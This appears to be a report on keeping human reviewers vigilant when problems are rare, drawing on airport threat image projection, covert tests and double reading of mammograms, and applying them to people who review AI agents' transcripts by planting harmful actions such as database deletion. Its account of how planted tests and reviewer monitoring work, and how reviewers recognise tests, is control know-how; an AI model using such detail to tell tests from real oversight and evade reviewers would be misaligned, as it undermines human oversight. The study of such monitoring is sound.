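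Broader research on prevalence suggests that people may often lose little sensitivity when targets are rare, which would leave little for planted errors to restore. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task with rare targets (1–30% of items) and one with targets in roughly half the items. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, and the interval (0.37 lower to 0.11 higher) includes no change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but it is unlikely to have created a difference of this size.

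The criterion shifted by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence. An employer can't use this to estimate the gain from raising the share of problems from 0.1% to 2%, because every study used a task with common targets as its comparison. Few studies used a prevalence below 1%.

### Feedback that makes people stricter

Caruso and colleagues' main finding appears to contradict the case for planting errors. When people were told after every item whether they had been right, their criterion rose by about one standard deviation more than when they got no feedback, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.08 to 1.86). But feedback was part of Wolfe's successful bursts, and it raised accuracy in Becker's last experiment.

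The contradiction disappears if the effect of feedback depends on how common it makes targets seem. People who get feedback on every item in a stream of harmless ones learn again and again that nothing was there, so targets seem rare, while those who get feedback only on planted errors, or only in a burst, see one target after another.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can reverse how people respond when targets become rare. They showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and reduced the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. People who got feedback on each answer became stricter about what they called blue, while those who got none became more lenient and began to call purplish dots blue. The researchers suggest that most mistakes are false alarms when targets are rare, so people who hear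 about their mistakes learn to say yes less often. They suggest that people without feedback notice only that they rarely say yes, and may compensate by saying it more often.

Caruso and colleagues point out that most reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how strict reviewers become about what they flag. The effect of feedback also complicates the earlier suggestion that employers tell reviewers what came of their flags. Where problems are rare, most of that feedback will be about false alarms, which could teach reviewers to flag less. With planted errors, employers could also tell reviewers what they missed, which would balance the feedback.

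Kunar and colleagues tested feedback about missed cancers without planting any. They asked 60 people with no medical training to search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, some participants saw a message saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, a figure the researchers had made up. Compared with people who got no message, they missed far fewer cancers (an effect size of 1.63) but raised far more false alarms (1.29), and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell scans with cancer from those without, did not change. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. When the researchers gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

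An employer cannot keep lying to its reviewers about their results, but planting errors would give it accurate figures to report. Milder appeals to motivation had mixed results in the same study. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the prevalence effect in a letter search but not with mammograms, while explaining the medical importance of the task did help with mammograms. Telling people that problems are common may do less than letting them encounter some. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that screeners adjusted to the number of threats only after experiencing it, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also distinguishes between expectations formed through experience and those set by instructions.

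### When more flagging is worth the cost

A shift in criterion can be worthwhile even if reviewers get no better at telling problems from harmless items. Suppose planted errors bring the reluctant reviewer in the earlier example back from 65% hits and 4% false alarms to 80% and 10%. In a batch of 1,000 transcripts with 20 problems, the reviewer then catches three more problems and raises 59 more false alarms.

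If each false alarm takes up half an hour of a colleague's time, at $100 an hour, the extra ones cost $2,950, or about $980 for each additional problem caught. That is a bargain if a missed problem means a leaked customer database, and a waste if it means a badly formatted report. In general, the shift pays when

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [rise in false alarm rate ÷ rise in hit rate]

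where p is the share of items that contain a problem. With p at 2%, the right-hand side is 49 × (0.06 ÷ 0.15), or about 20. With p at 0.2%, it is about 200, and each additional problem caught costs nearly $10,000. The time spent on planted transcripts comes on top of this. So the rarer the real problems are, the more harmful they have to be before planting is worthwhile.

When problems are rare, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible is right to flag less, because nearly all the doubtful cases will turn out to be harmless. This reluctance becomes harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the reviewer seldom hears about misses. Planted errors can correct it, provided the employer accepts the false alarms and does not scold reviewers for raising them.

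### When the alarm was only a test

Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may stop taking the problems they find seriously. If an employer plants errors in 2% of items and real problems occur in 0.1%, about 95% of the problems a reviewer comes across are tests. A reviewer who assumes that every problem is a test will nearly always be right, and so may be slow to act on a real one.

Chen and Howe's experiments are mildly reassuring about this. Their participants faced almost the same odds, since about 95% of the targets they saw were planted. They knew about the planting, yet they still seem to have found more of the real targets. But flagging a target took only a click. A screener who raises an alarm may hold up a queue, and a reviewer who stops an agent may interrupt hours of work, so suspecting that a target is only a test could matter more in those jobs.

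Reviewers may also relax just after a test. If planted errors arrive at regular intervals, reviewers can learn that the next stretch is probably safe, so the timing should be irregular. Reviewers who are told that an error was planted may also stop searching an item that contains a real one. Radiologists call a similar failure satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality overlooks another in the same image. An employer could guard against this by having the reviewer check the original item again after the planted error is removed.

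Employers may not need to tell reviewers immediately that an error was planted. In Becker's last experiment, half the students got no feedback, so planted displays looked like ordinary ones. For the target planted most often, the gain was almost the same without feedback (an effect size of 0.54) as with it (0.55), but the target planted less often showed a gain only with feedback. An employer might therefore wait until the end of a session to reveal the errors it plants often, so that reviewers have to treat each one as real until then. Someone would have to intercept the reviewers' reports before an incident team started work on a planted error.

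## Whether planted errors measure reviewers accurately

An employer knows where each planted error is, so it can also use planted errors to score reviewers. Airports do this to decide which screeners need retraining. A score is a fair basis for that decision only if it is reliable (the same person would get a similar score if measured again) and valid (it reflects how well they find real problems). The best evidence on both comes from threat image projection (TIP).

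### How threat image projection works

TIP adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of 1–4% of real bags. The software takes each picture from a library and puts it in a random position. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener examines the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners who miss a projected threat also get a message.

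Airports often add up the hits and misses every six months. At many airports in the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen. Some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the score. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, scores screeners every month and retrains those below a target, according to 2016 testimony from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

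Authorities keep many details secret. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and maximum share of bags with projected threats, and for the library to be renewed regularly so that screeners would not get used to the pictures. The figures were in an unpublished annex because they might help someone get past the controls.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), the largest study of these scores, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of cabin bags. It had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, one for each type of X-ray machine, with each weapon pictured from four angles.

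### How many planted images a score needs

Luck has a large effect on a score based on a few images. One screener might get a pistol lying flat in a nearly empty bag, while another gets a bomb hidden behind a laptop. To find out how much luck mattered, the researchers randomly divided each screener's images into two halves and compared the hit rates. If the same people did well in both halves, the score was measuring real differences between them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from these differences, so it is 0 when the variation is all luck and 1 when luck plays no part.

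Each half contains only half the images, so this comparison understates the reliability of the full score. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 corrects for this:

r₂ = (k × r₁) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on k times as many items. In the first half-year at the airport, scores based on 93 images had a reliability of 0.7. With twice as many images, the formula gives 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. With four times as many, it gives 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.90, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

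The formula was meant for tests in which everyone answers similar questions in one sitting, whereas TIP shows different images to different people over many months. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the formula's predictions with reliabilities they had measured directly for different numbers of images, and the two matched closely. An employer can use the formula to work out in advance how many planted errors it needs.

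The number also depends on what the score is used for. Textbooks on testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first impression of a person. When a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9.

| Half-year | Images needed for 0.7 | Images needed for 0.8 | Images needed for 0.9 | Screeners who saw too few for 0.8 |
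|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Seventh | 142 | 243 | 547 | 46% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 while the average hit rate stayed below 90%, as it did in the first five half-years. But retraining calls for a reliability of 0.8, and by the last half-year most screeners had not seen enough images to reach it. None had seen the 728 needed for 0.9. They fell short partly because more screeners were spending time on other work or on machines the study left out.

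Monthly scores are even less reliable. The average screener at this airport saw 345 projected images in half a year, or about 57 a month. The formula gives a score based on 57 images a reliability of about 0.6 in the first half-year and 0.4 in the last. American airports may project threats more often, so TSA's monthly scores may be more reliable than these, but TSA would need a lot of images per screener to decide fairly who needs retraining from one month's results.

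Reliability describes how well a score separates people, not how precise it is for one person. By a rough calculation, a reviewer who finds 80 of 100 planted errors probably has a true hit rate between 72% and 88%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than ten errors allow. The employer in the earlier example planted only ten and passed about half of the reviewers whose hit rate had dropped from 80% to 65%. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 73, it would pass about 6% of them and retrain about 3% of those still at 80%.

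### Why better screeners were harder to score

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years because the average hit rate rose. When most screeners find nearly all the images, the scores of good and very good screeners can differ only slightly, which psychologists call a ceiling effect.

In an invented example, screeners find 80% of projected threats on average, their true hit rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, and each screener needs about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7. If the average then rises to 92% and the standard deviation falls to three points, the variance due to chance falls by about half, because results near 100% vary less from one set of images to the next. But the variance between screeners' true hit rates falls by three quarters, so chance accounts for a larger share of the differences in scores, and the number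 of images needed rises to about 190.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem. They followed 333 cabin-bag screeners for seven months, using the standard library, and compared each person's hit rate on odd days with their hit rate on even days. Even with all seven months of data, the correlation between the two was only 0.33. Hit rates were very high, and the screeners may have reached their ceiling while getting used to the system.

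Scores for 74 screeners of hold baggage were much more consistent. Police experts had chosen 64 bombs, and the researchers combined each with eight bags of varying difficulty. The correlation between scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. These images were harder, so screeners' scores could vary more. The researchers had also prepared complete images of the bags in advance, so each image was equally difficult every time it appeared. The study cannot show whether the harder images or their fixed difficulty did more to make the scores consistent.

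An employer can reduce the ceiling effect by replacing easy items. Buser and colleagues recommend doing so when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the pictures that screeners almost always find. Hofer and Schwaninger would consider dropping the very hardest items as well, since an item that everyone misses can't be used to tell better screeners from worse ones either. But removing easy items lowers scores even if reviewers are as good as before, so the employer would have to adjust its pass mark, or keep a few old items in the library to compare one period with the next.

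### Whether high scorers find real weapons

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial pictures. Buser and colleagues checked this by comparing TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items.

A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in TIP score. The average screener found 79% of smuggled items, so one who scored a standard deviation above the mean would find roughly 85%, and one who scored a standard deviation below would find roughly 72%. The analysis controlled for the kind of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test. Difficulty mattered far more than the screener's score, since the odds of passing were 88% lower on the hardest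 tests than on the easiest.

This is good evidence that the score is valid, but it has limits. The comparison used an average of 1,072 projected images per screener, about three times as many as a screener saw in half a year, so a normal half-yearly score would predict test results less well. It also included images from the six months before and after each test, so it shows that the two results are correlated, but not that an employer could have forecast who would fail. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one dataset and none in another.

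Screeners also found a smaller share of real threats than of projected ones. The score is therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking one screener over time, than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

### Covert tests that screeners saw coming

Covert tests cover parts of the job that TIP does not, such as searching a bag by hand or patting someone down. They also remind screeners that real threats exist. A screener who has only seen projected threats may learn to treat a suspicious bag as safe once the message shows that nothing was projected into it.

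Covert tests are expensive, and so too rare to score individuals. In the European study, screeners who were covertly tested at least once averaged about two and a half tests each over four years. The tests also work only if nobody recognises them. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat its own staff's tests at 40 airports, and according to GAO, screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, and its officials suspected that local staff had not kept the tests secret.

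The agency then had teams from headquarters repeat some of the local tests. GAO (2019) compared the results over three six-month periods and found that screeners at the checkpoint still did better when local staff ran the test. The difference was larger than TSA's own limit for acceptable data. For checked baggage, the difference was within that limit. The auditors also saw how screeners might have known they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that the testers always used the same bag.

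Another TSA office had stricter rules. It told the airport's security director only just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after the first round, because it had no reliable way to stop word from spreading. It also excluded results from screeners it had already tested with the same item.

Even a well-hidden test measures only how well reviewers catch the threats it includes. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attacks through the faster lanes for passengers who had passed a background check, but only one of the 30 test scenarios planned for local and headquarters teams in 2017 involved those lanes. A failed test may also give little indication of how to fix the problem. Testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the procedure seriously, and those GAO observed chose one of the three by default after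 ruling out the other two.

According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA analysed several months of TIP results in 2017 and decided that TIP helped keep screeners vigilant but could not guide the design of training, because it introduces projected threats at random. TSA planned to rely on covert tests and intelligence instead.

### Odd pictures, easy bags and familiar weapons

Projected threats can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, or artifact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a solid object like the heel of a shoe, or one that lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They also thought that 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top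 of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected the weapon into a bag.

A screener who learned to look for artifacts could get a high score without being good at finding weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this by showing the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the projected threat. Weapons at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that passed through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that an odd angle catches the eye early in a search, whereas screeners notice that a gun passes through a shoe only after they have seen the gun.

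The badly angled images had little effect on scores. Without them, screeners at the airport would have missed about 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%. Bags with few contents to hide a weapon inflated the score much more. When the researchers left these out, the hit rate fell by about ten percentage points. They would still keep some projected threats in simple bags and trays, and their earlier paper warns that screeners might otherwise stop looking there.

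This is more reassuring about the average score than about individual scores. A few screeners might rely heavily on artifacts while most ignore them, and the study did not look for such differences. It also counted only artifacts that screeners could consciously identify, and few screeners have ever seen a real bomb on an X-ray.

Reviewers can also score well without skill by recognizing planted errors they have seen before. Hit rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at the job or more familiar with the image library, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Screeners probably didn't remember individual pictures. Someone who worked there throughout would have seen about 2,800 projected images from two libraries of about 1,000 each, so each picture would have come up once or twice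 on average. But each weapon appeared in four pictures, so screeners could have learned to recognize the weapons. A transcript is probably easier to remember than an X-ray, and easier to describe to a colleague, because it has a story.

### The missing false alarm rate

TIP scores for cabin bags are hit rates only, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Two screeners who both find 85% of projected threats get the same score, even if one flags 5% of harmless bags and the other flags 20%. The first is much better at telling threats from harmless bags, with a d′ of 2.68 compared with 1.88.

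The airport's system did count the bags that screeners rejected when no threat had been projected. But many of these bags contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a tray, so the screeners were right to reject them. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of such rejections ranged from 0% to 19% of bags across screeners, which suggests that screeners differ widely in how readily they flag a bag.

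In hold baggage, the researchers solved the problem by planting harmless bags too. Each of their bags appeared both with and without its bomb, so they could properly measure every screener's false alarm rate. This is possible because screeners of hold baggage often work away from the passengers. At a cabin checkpoint, the screener can see that a planted bag on the screen doesn't match the one on the belt.

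### The same arithmetic for transcripts

Nobody seems to have published how reliable scores based on planted errors are for people who review AI agents. I will assume for now that each reviewer needs 100 planted transcripts for a reliability of 0.7, the same number the screeners needed, and reads 40 transcripts a day, including the planted ones.

| Share of transcripts that are planted | Planted transcripts a day | Reviews needed for 100 planted transcripts | Working days |
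|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (as at the airport) | 1.2 | 3,450 | 86 |
| 10% | 4 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 25% | 10 | 400 | 10 |

At the airport's rate, a score takes more than four months, by which time the reviewer may have improved, burned out or left. The average screener in the European study saw 100 projected images in about seven and a half weeks, despite spending only part of each shift at the X-ray screen. A reviewer who approves single actions could reach 100 sooner. With 240 requests a day, as in the earlier illustration, and 2.9% of them planted, it would take about 14 working days. Small teams that read only the transcripts left after software filtering would take much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, roughly what Anthropic's staff read, a whole team would need 69 weeks to see 100 planted ones at the airport's rate.

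If a quarter of all transcripts are planted, the wait falls to ten days, but reviewers spend a quarter of their time on planted transcripts. They will probably also flag more readily when they see a problem in every fourth transcript than when they see one a month, so a score from two weeks of heavy planting may overstate what they catch during the rest of the year.

The figure of 100 is uncertain because it depends on how much reviewers differ. If they found half of the planted problems on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, about 24 planted transcripts each would give a reliability of 0.7. At a planting rate of 10%, that takes six working days. Reviewers of agents may well differ this much, since beginners and advanced programmers differed widely in the programming experiment described earlier. A company could measure how much its reviewers differ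 by giving them all the same few dozen transcripts. As long as reviewers do not discuss the transcripts, this also prevents anyone from scoring higher because they happened to get easier ones.

Where individual scores would take too long, an employer can pool a team's results. If 2.9% of transcripts are planted, five reviewers who each read 40 a day would together see 100 planted ones in about 17 working days. The pooled score cannot show who needs retraining, but it can show whether the team is getting worse or a new schedule has helped, provided the change is large. Between two periods with 100 planted transcripts each, a fall from 80% to 65% would usually stand out from chance, while a fall to 75% would not. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, which planted one dangerous command per session, was an extreme case of pooling. It gave a good measure of over a thousand people as a group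 but almost no information about any individual.

### Making planted transcripts and keeping them harmless

The quickest way to make a planted transcript is to insert a harmful action into a real one, much as TIP projects a gun into an X-ray image of a real bag. This is likely to leave artifacts. If the inserted step deletes a folder, a later step may still open a file in it, and a reviewer could catch the mismatch without judging whether the deletion was allowed.

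Planting whole transcripts is better, like the complete bags in Hofer and Schwaninger's study. A company could let an agent carry out the harmful action in an isolated copy of its systems, so that the rest of the transcript follows from it, and have an experienced reviewer check the result before using it. This is harder if reviewers can look up the project or ask the person who assigned the task, because the planted transcript then also needs a believable background.

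Each planted failure should have harmless counterparts as controls, preferably ones that look suspicious, such as an agent deleting a folder with the user's permission. Otherwise reviewers can score well by flagging everything that looks odd. Controls also take time to review, and 100 of them would double the number of planted transcripts. Where real problems are very rare, employers can estimate the false alarm rate without controls. Almost every unplanted transcript is then harmless, so the false alarm rate is close to the share of these that a reviewer flags, minus the flags that prove correct. Employers would have to separate flags for danger from flags for untidy work, or they would repeat the airports' trouble with liquids and laptops.

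Unlike a projected bomb, a planted command can do real damage, such as deleting a database, if a reviewer approves it and the system runs it. The software therefore has to block planted actions whatever the reviewer decides, then show the agent's original request so that the reviewer can judge it separately, as screeners do with the bag. As a second safeguard, the command could point to a decoy database. An attentive reviewer might notice that no such database exists, but that is a minor drawback compared with losing a real one if the first safeguard fails. The company should also mark planted transcripts in its records with labels that reviewers can't see, so that nobody later counts the transcripts as real incidents or trains a model on them.

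## Whether a second reader catches what the first misses

An employer can use scores to identify the reviewers who miss the most, but even the best reviewers miss some problems. Breast screening services address this with double reading, in which two people judge every case. If they disagree, a third person or a group decides, a step called arbitration.

### Double reading in English breast screening

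The CO-OPS trial found no benefit in reversing the order in which one of the two readers viewed the cases. Of its 46 NHS centres, 13 sent disagreements between the readers to a single third reader and 33 sent them to a group. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, to keep recalls down. Many readers are radiographers rather than doctors, and PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) opened arbitration to the most skilled of them.

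Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list other requirements of the NHS programme. Readers must judge at least 5,000 cases a year, take a yearly test on a standard set of mammograms and compare their results with those of their peers. Each centre also holds a monthly review of interval cancers, those that cause symptoms between screening rounds. Cheung, Press and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* that the minimum caseload is high by international standards, with the United States requiring only 480. At the speeds reported earlier, reading 5,000 cases takes around 90 hours. Those cases would contain about 43 detectable cancers, so even a reader at the minimum sees nearly one a week.

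The programme tells readers to judge independently, but only 16 of the 46 centres used software that hid the first reader's decision from the second.

### What the second reader adds

Three studies of breast cancer screening compared the first reader's decisions with the final result of double reading. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used English data from the CO-OPS trial, and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) used Dutch data. The smallest study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, is from Spain.

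| | England | Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 | 28,636 |
| What happened after a disagreement | Arbitration | Recall | Consensus or arbitration |
| Cancers found per 1,000, first reader only | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, double reading | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Women recalled, first reader only | 4.8% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Women recalled, double reading | 4.1% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

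The second reader increased the number of cancers found by about 10% in England and 13% in the Netherlands. In Spain, the second reader found 11 more cancers, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

England also recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, so double reading did more than change the threshold for recall. The two English readers together wanted to recall 6.2% of women, but arbitrators rejected about a third of these recalls, which brought the rate below the first reader's. The Dutch service instead recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed. Its second readers found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

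These comparisons may overstate the gain from a second reader. Coolen and colleagues point out that readers might work differently if they knew nobody would check after them. The English figures also leave out any cancer that the first reader flagged and arbitrators dismissed. And the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive on average, so some might never have caused harm.

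In England, finding each extra cancer took about 1,280 second readings, or roughly 23 hours of reading, plus arbitration. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes a hospital service in Scotland that double-reads mammograms of women who already have symptoms. Its experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654, and four of those 36 women turned out to have cancer. A less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738. A second opinion seems to change less when experienced people judge clearer cases, although comparing two teams in different years can't establish that.

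### How correlated misses reduce the gain

Suppose each reader misses 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, the second reader catches 80% of whatever the first one missed, and only 4% of problems escape both. But a problem that one person overlooks is usually harder than average, so the next person is more likely to overlook it too. For two readers who each miss a share p of problems, and whose misses have a correlation of r,

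share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² term is the share both readers would miss if their misses were independent. The other term is the covariance of their misses, which is the correlation r multiplied by the variance of one reader's misses, p × (1 − p). If p is 20% and r is 0.5, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught if either reader can flag | Caught if both readers must flag |
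|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 92% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 84% | 76% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different problems and a flag from either one is enough to prompt action. If both have to flag a problem before anyone acts, adding a reader can only reduce the number of problems that get acted on.

Cooper and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two readers' misses in England. Among women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision, 4,123 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years. First readers missed 26% of these cancers and second readers missed 22%. If the misses were independent, both readers would have missed about 6% of the cancers, but both missed 19%, which implies a correlation of about 0.7.

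This estimate counts every interval cancer as a miss, but many were probably invisible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers and found no abnormality in 69%. If the same share of England's interval cancers was invisible, the correlation for visible ones is about 0.5, and second readers catch a little over half of the visible cancers that first readers miss.

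Agreement between readers can hide the cancers that both miss. England's second readers found 96% of the cancers that first readers found. Yet 768 women developed an interval cancer, and perhaps 240 of those cancers had been visible. If the readers were independent, the overlap would imply that only about 13 cancers had escaped both. A high rate of agreement is therefore not proof that an employer's reviewers miss little.

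### Why readers miss the same things

A second look at the same image is limited because some cancers are invisible or barely visible on it, but a different test can find some of them. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in which AI picked out women who had a clear mammogram but a high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI agents would be to inspect the server an agent changed instead of having a colleague reread the transcript.

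Shared training could also make readers miss the same things, though none of these studies measured that. England's readers qualify in one programme and take the same yearly test. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that readers still differ in how well they detect each type of abnormality, which makes a second reader more useful.

Seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader's. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers apparently copied some recalls, but seeing an all-clear did not make them less likely to recall a woman. A copied recall usually bypasses arbitration, so the likely result is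 more false alarms. Where the decision was hidden, the programme recalled 3.96% of women instead of 4.16% and found about as many cancers. However, this compares different centres, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions, so blinding may not explain the whole difference.

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues discuss found a larger effect on detection. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when the second reader could see it. The Dutch service recalled women whenever the two readers disagreed, so arbitrators could not reject an independent reader's flag. Hiding a verdict takes almost no effort when the software can do it, and either result would justify it.

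Readers may also look less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. These studies provide little evidence either way, because none compared the same people working alone and in pairs. England's second readers found slightly more cancers than its first readers, so they don't appear to have been less careful, but Cooper and colleagues suspect that senior staff more often read second.

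### Google's system as the second reader

An AI model learns differently from a radiologist, so it might miss different cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five NHS services. Some of the researchers work at Google. The AI flagged 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, while first readers had flagged 44%. Together, the first reader and the AI caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had caught. Part of this gain came from flagging more women, since the AI would have recalled 6.5% of them and the first readers recalled 5.5%.

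That comparison stopped before arbitration. In a companion study of 45,602 women at two London centres, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 NHS readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. In some cases both original readers were human, and in others the AI had replaced the second reader.

| Share flagged | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
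|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that the programme had originally missed, but this advantage almost disappeared after arbitration. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whom the original screening had cleared.

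The arbitrators often had good reasons to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the location of the cancer was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. Many of the women also had older mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI could not. The arbitrators correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, so about 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. Because so few of the flags were real cancers, it was sensible to dismiss most of them, but doing so meant missing most of the extra cancers the AI had found.

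Arbitration was also inconsistent. The table's first row includes only women the NHS had originally recalled. New arbitrators who saw the same two human opinions dismissed 7% of these cases.

The AI cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, while arbitrations rose by 53%. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two humans.

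Kelly and colleagues also ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11–12% of women for recall, two to three times as many as the human first readers did, and the researchers had to raise its threshold after about two weeks. They had set the original threshold on images about eight years old, and X-ray machines and readers' habits had changed since then.

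### Sweden's MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI scored each case from 1 to 10. One radiologist read cases that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, with two more years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced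 breast cancers*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

This is strong evidence that a service can drop the second reader for most cases without finding fewer cancers, if AI chooses those cases and helps the remaining reader. It is weaker evidence that the AI prevented harm from missed cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes as not statistically significant. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Later rounds might have found them in time, or they might never have caused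 harm. The follow-up results were more encouraging for the most aggressive types of interval cancer, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group.

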